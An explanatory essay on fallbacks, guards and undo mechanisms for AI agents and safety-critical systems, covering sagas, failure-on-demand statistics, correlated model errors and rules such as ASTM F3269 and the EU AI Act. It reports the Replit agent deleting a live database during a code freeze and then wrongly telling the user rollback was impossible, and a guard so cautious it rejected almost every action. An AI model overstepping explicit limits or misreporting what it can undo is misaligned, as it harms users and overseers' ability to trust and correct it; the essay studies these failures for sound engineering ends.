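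At its most cautious, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. That is tolerable in a game that can end at any time. In the booking example, the same guard might reject every remaining action after the agent had cancelled the Friday seat, and the experiment's scoring would not count this as harm. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

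An agent can also decide to stop without a guard telling it to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri et al., 2025) tested 12 language models as agents that were told they could quit a task if they weren't confident they could complete it safely. The tests ran in ToolEmu, an environment in which another language model imitates the tools. With explicit instructions about when to quit, the agents' safety scores rose by an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03.

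This is a large gain for a few sentences of instructions. But no real seat or file was at stake, and average scores don't show how well the agents chose the moment to quit. Quitting avoids the problem if the agent recognises the danger before it cancels the Friday seat, but one step later it has the same result as a block. An instruction to quit when unsure therefore also needs to tell the agent what to put right first or whom to inform.

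Asking a person depends on that person answering in time as well as judging well. If the airline holds the Saturday seat for 20 minutes and the customer replies after 30, she loses the seat. An approval can also go out of date. LeanGuard therefore ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and the current records, and accepts it only once. If the fare changes after the customer agrees, the agent has to ask again.

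### Undoing what the agent has done

Database engineers faced a similar problem long before language-model agents. An ordinary database transaction either finishes completely or changes nothing. To ensure this, the database often locks the data involved until the transaction ends. This is impractical for a task that takes hours, because other transactions that need the same data have to wait. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into short transactions and preparing a compensating transaction for each one that might have to be undone.

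Write T1, T2 and so on for the steps, and C1, C2 and so on for the compensating actions. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, if every step succeeds
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, if the task stops after step j

A compensating action cancels the effect of a step without restoring the exact earlier state. To cancel a reservation, for instance, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It cannot restore the earlier number, because other customers may have booked since then.

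In the booking, the agent has cancelled the Friday seat (T1) and charged the card (T2) when the guard blocks the purchase. The system should refund the card (C2) and rebook the Friday seat (C1). The refund will usually work, but the rebooking may fail because the airline can sell the seat to someone else as soon as the agent cancels it.

Suppose the guard stops one change in 100 at this point, and the airline has already resold the seat in one of every 20 such cases. Undoing then fails for one customer in 2,000. A company that handles 10,000 changes a day would leave five people a day without a seat, even though it had a compensating action for every step.

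Compensating actions can also fail and need a fallback of their own. Garcia-Molina and Salem considered what to do if an error in a compensating action's program makes it fail, and one of their answers was to have a person fix the problem.

Designers can often avoid the problem by reordering the steps. If the agent buys the Saturday seat before cancelling Friday, a block on the purchase leaves the customer with her original seat. If the cancellation then fails, she has two seats and may lose money, but she can still fly. The step that is hardest to reverse should come last, so that no later step can fail after it. A guard can enforce this order with a rule that the agent must not cancel the old seat until the airline has confirmed the new one.

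Builders of agents have begun to adopt these ideas. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of language-model agents that plan together. It adds a lasting record of completed steps, because language models lose track of what they have done, and separate agents to check the work, because the models are poor at checking their own. *STRATUS* (2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. If a repair makes matters worse, the system undoes it before trying another. Its safety argument is based on the assumptions that undoing restores the earlier state and that only one agent changes the service at a time. A company can arrange this within its own computers, but a customer's agent cannot stop an airline from selling seats to other people while the agent decides.

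Undo also has to be prepared in advance. Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists methods that agent designers can borrow from databases and file systems: recording each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions, adding corrections instead of overwriting data, and making backups that the agent cannot alter. None of these methods can undo an email that someone has already read. The sender can only follow it with an apology or a correction, which is a weak compensating action.

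### When the agent is wrong about its own undo

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing. According to Vanlightly, who draws on Lemkin's posts, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The company also began to separate the databases that agents use for development from those that hold live data. Lemkin himself is the source for what the agent told him, but Masad's statement supports the main point that the data could be restored.

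The fallback worked, but the agent described it wrongly. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the data, or made new changes that complicated the recovery. Wrongly believing that a deletion is reversible could be worse, because someone may then approve it too readily. People should learn what a system can undo by reading its documentation and testing it, rather than by asking the agent that caused the damage.

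Vanlightly describes a similar case with Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a computer. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and its attempts to move the files there one at a time destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder.

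The agent could not undo its work because its recovery relied on the same false belief that had caused the damage. This is a common-cause failure, as on Ariane 5. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need tools and records that do not depend on the agent. A simple program that had copied the folder beforehand could have restored it without diagnosing the error.

### Actions approved in advance

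A compensating action also needs the guard's approval. A refund is a payment, so a guard that has blocked one payment may block the refund too. If the guard fails closed, it blocks any action it cannot check, and checks are most likely to fail when something has already gone wrong. Designers can avoid this by having someone approve a few fallback actions before the agent starts work.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses advance approval for robots that a language model directs. An operator signs a "mission" that states which robot may act, what it may do, with which objects, where and until when. The gate rejects any action that is outside the mission or whose details are missing or unclear. If a hospital robot finds the nurses' station on its route closed, it cannot choose another destination, but it can stop, ask the operator, or wait for a newly signed mission.

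Meanwhile, nobody receives the medicine the robot is carrying, so the gate's refusal isn't harmless either. Chepuri and Srivastava include an emergency controller in the trusted base and treat emergency behaviour separately from their proofs about ordinary actions. This makes sense because a robot should be able to stop for a person in its path even without a valid, unexpired mission. But anything that can bypass the ordinary checks needs its own strict conditions.

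For the booking, the company could approve a refund in advance under these conditions:

- The money goes back to the card that the agent charged during this task.
- The refund is no larger than the charge.
- The airline has not issued the new ticket.
- The agent has not already made the refund.

Under these conditions, even a badly mistaken agent can do little harm with the permission. At worst, it refunds the customer when she would have preferred to keep trying for a seat, and the company has accepted that downside beforehand. The guard must take the facts from the card company's and the airline's records, because the agent might be wrong about whether it has charged the card, just as Gemini CLI was wrong about the folder.

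Rebooking the Friday seat is harder to approve in advance. If the price has gone up, someone has to decide how much the company will pay to restore the customer's original booking. A £50 limit will leave some customers stranded, but without a limit a single mistake could be very expensive. The company can decide this before any customer is waiting, but it has to guess what Friday seats will cost.

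A signature shows who approved an action but not whether the approval was wise. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that if an operator confirms the wrong destination, the gate will enforce the mistake. Approving an action in advance therefore shifts trust to whoever wrote the conditions. That person had more time to think than an operator in an emergency but knew less about the situation.

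## How much testing does a rarely used fallback need?

A company may approve a refund in advance as an agent's fallback and then not need it for a year. If the card company changes its software in the meantime, the refund may stop working without anyone noticing. If the same fault affected ordinary payments, customers would complain within a day.

Faults in an idle fallback stay hidden until somebody tests it or it is needed in an emergency. Some faults develop over time, such as a valve rusting open, and engineers can find those by repeating the same test. Others have been in the design from the start, and repeating a test the fallback has already passed will not reveal them.

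### Faults that arrive between tests

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank. A control system regulates how fast the tank fills. If it fails and the tank is about to overflow, a separate safety system with its own level sensor closes a shutdown valve. If that valve has stuck open, the fault has no effect until the valve is needed.

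Engineers call the probability that a fallback won't work when it is needed its *probability of failure on demand*. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test the unit every T hours and repair whatever they find. The probability that the unit is broken t hours after a test is:

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

This rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the average is:

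(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand use a fault rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one fault in about 57 years. At that rate, testing monthly (T = 730 hours) instead of yearly (T = 8,760 hours) lowers the average probability of failure on demand from 0.0088 to 0.0007.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts rarely used safety functions into four bands, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* sets out:

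| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Unit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | – |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Tested yearly (0.0088) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Tested monthly (0.0007) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | – |

Yearly testing only just keeps the unit in level 2. The tank's safety system works only if its sensor, computer and valve all work, so engineers have to add their probabilities of failure. If each is 0.0088, the total is 0.026, which puts the system in level 1.

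The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but many tests don't. Moving a valve partway shows that it isn't stuck, for example, but not that it closes tightly. Faults that the test cannot reveal build up over the unit's whole life. Yokogawa, which sells industrial safety systems, gives a formula for this, where c is the share of faults the test reveals and L is the unit's lifetime:

½ × c × λT + ½ × (1 − c) × λL

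If the test reveals 90 per cent of faults and the unit stays in service for 20 years, yearly testing gives 0.025 and monthly testing gives 0.018. A yearly test that reveals 99 per cent of faults gives 0.010. So improving the yearly test helps more here than running the less thorough test every month.

Testing can also take the fallback out of service. If each test takes D hours and the main system keeps running unprotected, the fallback is unavailable for an extra D/T of the time. With eight-hour tests, the total fraction of time without a working fallback is higher for monthly testing (0.0117) than for yearly testing (0.0097). It is lowest when T = √(2D/λ), which is just under four months here and gives 0.0057. Testing adds no such risk if the plant shuts down for the test.

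### What a second backup adds

Suppose the engineers install a second, identical unit, and either one can stop the overflow. The fallback now fails only if both units are broken. If they break independently and engineers test both once a year, the average is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3 ≈ 1.0×10⁻⁴

Multiplying the two averages would give 0.8×10⁻⁴, which is too low because the units are tested together, so both are most likely to be broken just before the tests. Testing them six months apart instead lowers the average chance that both are broken to about 0.6×10⁻⁴.

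These figures assume that no single cause breaks both units. Lundteigen and Rausand allow for shared causes with a factor β, the share of faults that disable every unit at once. They treat these faults as one extra component that the whole system depends on:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 5 per cent, the first part is 0.9×10⁻⁴ and the second is 4.4×10⁻⁴. The total, 5.3×10⁻⁴, is about five times the figure for independent units, even though 95 per cent of the faults are independent.

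| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One unit, tested yearly | 88×10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent units, tested yearly | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Two units, 5% of faults shared, tested yearly | 5.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Three units, 5% of faults shared, tested yearly | 4.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Two units, 5% of faults shared, tested monthly | 0.4×10⁻⁴ |

A third unit therefore cuts the risk by only about a sixth, while monthly testing cuts it by more than 90 per cent. Designers can also try to reduce β. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, avoids installing a change in several of its data-centre zones at once, so that a bad one is less likely to disable them all.

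Monthly testing helps only with shared faults that arise over time and that the test can reveal. Repeating the same tests would not have found a design error like Ariane 5's.

IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, meaning that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that the standard's average therefore does not suit software, because it measures how much of the time a unit is out of action, whereas a faulty program is usually still running when it gives a wrong answer. For software, the probability of failure depends on how often an emergency produces an input that the program gets wrong, so adding a second program helps only if it gets different inputs wrong.

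### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One way to look for that difference is to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions together and take the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its results with a reference program's. Six versions never failed, and another 17 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000.

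If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

The shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, in which case keeping the teams apart does not prevent shared mistakes.

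In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working versions from different combinations of agent, language model and programming language. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 429. Many versions made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

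Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, while majority-vote groups of three failed on an average of 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that version, the average for single versions would have been 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, averaging about 416 each.

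*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24 per cent. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program has to handle, which is a bad sign for fallbacks because they usually start in unusual conditions. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so newer ones may do better.

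Language models also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

It is unclear whether better models will help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that programs by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The first study compared answers to questions, while the second compared failed software tests. The overlap in errors also depends heavily on which two models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on the same set of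 questions. In comparisons where at least one model was wrong, one pair gave the same wrong answer 46.5 per cent of the time and another pair did so 2.1 per cent of the time. A developer who wants one model to monitor another should therefore measure the overlap for that pair on the task the models will do.

### What false triggers cost

A fallback that always works as designed can still do more harm than good if the monitor triggers it too often. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, 100 of which would cause harm without intervention. The monitor catches 99 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the safe steps. The fallback causes harm in 1 per cent of its uses, just as a car that brakes sharply is sometimes hit from behind.

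- The monitor catches 99 hazards and misses one.
- It also triggers on 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe steps, or about 10,000 times.
- The fallback therefore runs about 10,100 times and causes 101 harms.
- With the missed hazard, the total is about 102 harms, against 100 without a guard.

Small changes to the monitor or the fallback can make the guard worthwhile:

| Hazards caught | False alarms on safe steps | Uses in which the fallback harms | Total harms |
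|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | – | 100 |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 102 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 12 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 21 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 11 |

The monitor that catches only 90 per cent of hazards does far better than the one in the original example, because it raises a tenth as many false alarms. A high detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a guard makes people safer.

Each genuine trigger prevents one harm, and every trigger, genuine or false, causes h harms on average, where h is the probability that the fallback does harm. The guard therefore reduces harm if:

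genuine triggers / all triggers > h

In the original example, 99 of 10,098 triggers (0.98 per cent) are genuine, just below the 1 per cent the guard needs to break even. If the harms differ in severity, designers can multiply the left side by the average damage a genuine trigger prevents, and the right side by the average damage the fallback does when it goes wrong. If being hit from behind is a tenth as bad as the crash the brake prevents, the guard is clearly worth having.

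The same reasoning applies to a single decision. If p is the probability that continuing will cause harm, and the harms are equally bad, switching is better when p is greater than h. With h at 1 per cent, the car should brake even if the monitor estimates only a 2 per cent chance of a crash. A monitor that switches only when p exceeds 50 per cent switches much too late. But this rule compares switching now with never switching. If the fallback will still work a moment later, it may be better to wait for another measurement, but at the edge of the recoverable set there is no time to wait.

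### How many clean trials are enough?

These calculations need a value for h, and engineers can try to estimate it by running the fallback many times. Suppose it completes n trials without doing harm. If the true probability of harm is h, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − h)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nh)

If each trial has probability h of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials falls to 5 per cent when nh is about 3. So if n trials produce no harm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that h is no greater than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It works for any kind of failure, including failure on demand.

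A team needs 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that its fallback fails at most 1 per cent of the time, 3,000 for 0.1 per cent and 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. At one trial a month, 300 trials would take 25 years. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the team needs about 474 trials to support the 1 per cent claim.

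If the team then corrects the program, or retrains a learned fallback, strictly speaking it should restart the count of trials, because the new version has no test record. Earlier trials still provide some evidence if the change is small, but the rule of three cannot be used to calculate how much.

This method cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. For safety functions that work continuously, the strictest band of IEC 61508 extends down to one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not solve the problem. Engineers could multiply the failure rates of two programs only if they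 knew that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment could show this at such low rates.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the emergencies the fallback will face. Stopping a car safely 300 times on one dry test track is little evidence that it will stop safely on a wet motorway, and the 300 stops may be hardly more informative than ten.

### Breaking things on purpose

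Engineers can make tests more realistic with *fault injection*, in which they deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. For example, they might disconnect the camera on a moving test car. Commanding an emergency stop would test only the fallback, while disconnecting the camera also tests whether the monitor detects the fault and whether the switch to the fallback works. Fault injection would probably have exposed many of the faulty error handlers that Yuan and colleagues found.

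But an injected fault may reproduce a warning signal without its cause. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, describes a program that requests memory and uses slower storage if the request fails. A tester can make the request fail on a healthy machine and watch the program switch over. In a real failure, the whole machine would probably be short of memory, and other programs might be competing for the same slow storage. The fallback could then make the machine even slower.

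Gabrielson also describes a fallback that brought down Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site had started showing delivery times beside each product. The database that held them could not keep up with the traffic, so each web server kept recent answers in a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once.

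The database locked up and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses around the world used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

Injecting a fault into one cache would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 100 servers each made 200 requests a second, and the database could handle 5,000. A test that disabled one cache would have sent the database only 200 requests a second, and the fallback would have passed. The real failure, with every cache down, would have sent the database 20,000. Engineers would have had to disable at least 26 caches at once to see the overload, and would have had little reason to try this unless they already suspected a common cause.

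Tests can also miss a dependency that matters only in an emergency. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 2017 incident in which a fault logged large numbers of users out of their accounts. The response teams had planned to coordinate through Google Hangouts and Google Meet, which depended on the services that had failed. In a separate Google Calendar outage, engineers had tested a change thoroughly, but Google acknowledges that their tests did not follow the same path through the software as real use.

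### Amazon's case for avoiding fallbacks

Gabrielson writes that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its distributed systems. He uses "fallback" to mean a different mechanism for achieving the same result, which is narrower than the meaning used here. Such mechanisms are hard to test, and a faulty one may go unnoticed for years, by which time the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. They also make the system operate in an unfamiliar way just when other things are breaking.

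He also asks why anyone should accept the fallback's drawbacks. Engineers could use the second method all the time if it is more reliable than the first, and if it is less reliable, they are switching to it when the system is already in trouble. However, a method can be too expensive or restrictive for daily use and still be right for an emergency, like a car's emergency brake.

Amazon prefers to spend the effort on making the main system more reliable or on removing the need for a fallback. For instance, AWS sends security credentials to its customers' machines in advance, and the credentials stay valid for many hours. If the system that sends them fails briefly, the machines keep using the credentials they already have.

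If a second path is unavoidable, Amazon's engineers run it as often as possible during normal operation. A program might send every request down both paths and choose at random which answer to use. Some systems also send duplicate requests constantly, so that a failure does not cause a sudden increase in traffic like the one that locked up the database.

Constant use shortens T, the interval between tests in λT/2, from months to seconds. If the second path handles ten requests a second, it completes 300 trials in half a minute under real customer traffic. This is much stronger evidence than a yearly test, although it still covers only ordinary conditions.

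Relying on a robust main system is also risky. Gabrielson suggests Amazon's DynamoDB database as a more reliable alternative to a fallback between two databases. In October 2025, DynamoDB failed in Amazon's Northern Virginia region for nearly three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), and problems in other services continued until the next afternoon. InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses triggered the failure. Constant use had not exposed the defect, and customers with no alternative had to wait. DynamoDB may still fail less often than a neglected fallback would.

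### Emergencies that nobody can rehearse

Amazon's approach works when trying the fallback does little harm. A shopping site can send one request in 100 through its fallback, and if something goes wrong, a few customers see a slow page. But a drone company cannot test its fallback by cutting the motors and opening the parachute on one delivery in 100, and a car company cannot test emergency stops in front of lorries.

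Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, someone has to write the flights on whiteboards, even though they are hard to read and update. He also concedes that overload is hard to reproduce in a test, even for a company with plenty of computers.

Engineers can sometimes rehearse part of such an emergency. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* explains that Google Search is designed to search a smaller part of its index when overloaded, and that its engineers push groups of search computers beyond their rated capacity to check that they still perform acceptably. This is fairly close to a real overload. It does not show what would happen if the overload came during a power cut that also disabled the engineers' tools, but it tests the fallback under the pressure most likely to break it.

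The drone company can run similar partial tests. It can check the parachute's battery and release circuit before every flight, which keeps T very short for those parts. It can also drop 300 drones over an empty field, in different winds and from different heights. If every parachute opens, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent would fail in similar conditions. The company would need further trials, or some other reason, to believe the parachute will open on a drone that is already spinning or on fire.

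## What do standards and laws require of a fallback?

The drone company also has to satisfy whoever permits its flights. A regulator could ask only whether the drone has a parachute. It could also ask for evidence that the parachute works, that the monitor releases it in time, and that a drone coming down under it will not land on a motorway. Rules differ widely in how much of this they demand:

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that the fallback is safe |
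|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, a voluntary aircraft standard | A fallback, monitor and switch | Yes, for all the conditions in which the aircraft relies on them |
| UN Regulation 157, for lane keeping on motorways | A specified stopping manoeuvre | Some, through tests and an audit |
| UN Regulation 185, for automated driving, adopted in 2026 | A fallback that the manufacturer designs | Yes, as part of a wider safety argument |
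| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A way to halt in a safe state | Not spelled out |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The ability to shut a model down | Developers had to consider harm from a shutdown |
| Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure | A risk management policy | Nothing specific |

### The aircraft standard

ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires the most of a fallback. It is mainly for uncrewed aircraft and covers functions not developed to the usual aerospace standards, such as a neural network or software from the car industry.

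The guard has to meet a higher standard than the agent. The agent may remain "unassured", but the monitor, the switch, the fallback and a component that checks incoming data must all be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously.

The level of assurance the guard needs depends on what the agent does. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the standard that requires the guard's components to have the same level of assurance that the agent's job would normally require. If the agent does a job that needs level A, the strictest level in aviation, the monitor, switch and fallback need level A too. The published version leaves the level to a safety assessment but recommends basing it on the hazards that would follow if the agent failed, so the result will often be the same.

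Designers also have to work out where the guard protects the aircraft. They identify the conditions in which each fallback provably keeps it safe (R1, R2 and so on) and those in which each monitor provably detects trouble (M1, M2 and so on). The guard's coverage is then:

(R1 ∪ R2 ∪ …) ∩ (M1 ∪ M2 ∪ …)

At least one fallback and at least one monitor must work. Suppose a drone is meant to fly at up to 120 metres. Its landing routine works below 25 metres, its parachute needs at least 40 metres to open, and its monitor works up to 100 metres. The drone is therefore covered from 0 to 25 metres and from 40 to 100 metres.

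ASTM allows coverage to consist of separate pieces like these, but requires designers to use the system only inside them. To climb from one to the other, this drone would have to pass through 15 metres where it has no protection. The company would have to add another fallback, find a parachute that opens lower, or keep the drone below 25 metres.

Designers could not tell from the formula alone that a good fallback was paired with a monitor that triggers too late, the combination that failed in Pandya and colleagues' driving tests. Under a separate requirement, they must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and set the trigger early enough to allow for them. They must also ensure that the fallback is ready when the monitor selects it, that it uses only assured data, and that the system detects failures in the guard's components.

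These requirements address most of the ways a fallback can fail, but the designer still decides what counts as safe. ASTM defines a safe state as one within "acceptable limits". If those limits cover only the aircraft's speed and height, a parachute with complete safety evidence can still land the drone on a motorway.

The standard is also lenient towards human fallbacks. It requires fallbacks to be assured and allows a human to serve as one. But an appendix on ground-collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unassured function that the automatic system guards, and a footnote explains that a pilot's licence does not fully cover the ways people fail. It is hard to see why the same licence would be enough when the pilot is the fallback.

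### A prescribed stop on the motorway

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, is more prescriptive. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request, then turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, in most cases at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

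At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. The automation therefore has to drive safely for over half a kilometre after signalling the driver to take over.

An inspector can check this manoeuvre on a test track, but in its basic form it can leave the car stationary in a live lane. Later amendments let suitably equipped cars change lanes during the manoeuvre. The regulation also requires authorities to audit the manufacturer's evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, so manufacturers cannot rely on the prescribed stop alone.

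Even defining the end of such a manoeuvre is difficult. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. In June, BSI changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that the driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The new definition is much easier to apply, because anyone can see whether a car has stopped. But it could include a car stopped just beyond a blind bend, which the old definition would probably have excluded.

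### The new UN driving rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, states in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the Global Technical Regulation.

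Connected Automated Driving expected the new regulation to enter into force in about a month, but new UN Regulations usually take at least six.

Both texts rely on a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules depend more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

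The fallback's goal is now called a "mitigated risk condition". The rules specify when a vehicle must reach one, but not how, or what the final state should be. Under proposed official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle would be expected to be stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of stopping places include the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. These differ greatly in risk, so the manufacturer has to explain in its safety case why the chosen one is acceptable.

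The drafters also left open how much the presence of a person should matter. Some automated features need a "fallback user" who takes over on request, while others do not. SAE, an engineering standards body, argued in April 2026 that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A few days later, experts recommended that the guidance not explain the differences, because the working group had not fully explored them.

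Monitoring after sale may miss some of the most useful evidence. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the draft required no such report if the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

Suppose one company's cars reach the condition 1,000 times out of 1,000, but stop in a live lane 200 times. Another company's cars reach it 990 times out of 1,000, always on the shoulder. Under this rule, the first company reports nothing and the second reports ten failures, although the second company's fallback may well be safer. Injuries would presumably have to be reported under other rules, but near misses might not. The adopted text could differ, since late amendments changed the fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

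*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes revising the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles so that manufacturers collect better evidence. It argues that a success rate means little unless the manufacturer states the road conditions, the type of fault, the traffic situation, the manoeuvre and the time available. Each time a fallback is used, the manufacturer would record how long the car took to detect the fault, begin the fallback and reach its final state. It would also record where the car stopped, which would distinguish the two companies.

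### A stop button in the AI Act

The EU AI Act applies similar ideas to AI in general, in much less detail. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup is one option among several.

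The words "in a safe state" imply that stopping can be unsafe, but the article gives no method for showing that a state is safe. For example, suppose an AI system controls the pumps in a town's water supply. A hospital may run out of water if stopping the system turns the pumps off, and a tank may overflow if it leaves them on. The provider may have to make the system hand over to a simple controller that keeps the water level steady, and that controller then needs its own evidence that it is safe.

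The Act's general duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks could also cover harm from the stop. The older EU Machinery Directive, from 2006, addresses this more directly by requiring an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. But the European standards bodies fell behind, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

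No harmonised standard yet seems to define how a provider should show that the state after a stop is safe. Until one does, providers will have to make their own case, perhaps borrowing from standards for machinery or aircraft.

### Harm from a shutdown

California nearly enacted a law that addressed this harm directly. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to build the ability to shut them down fully and promptly and, while building it, to consider, where appropriate, the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly objecting to its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

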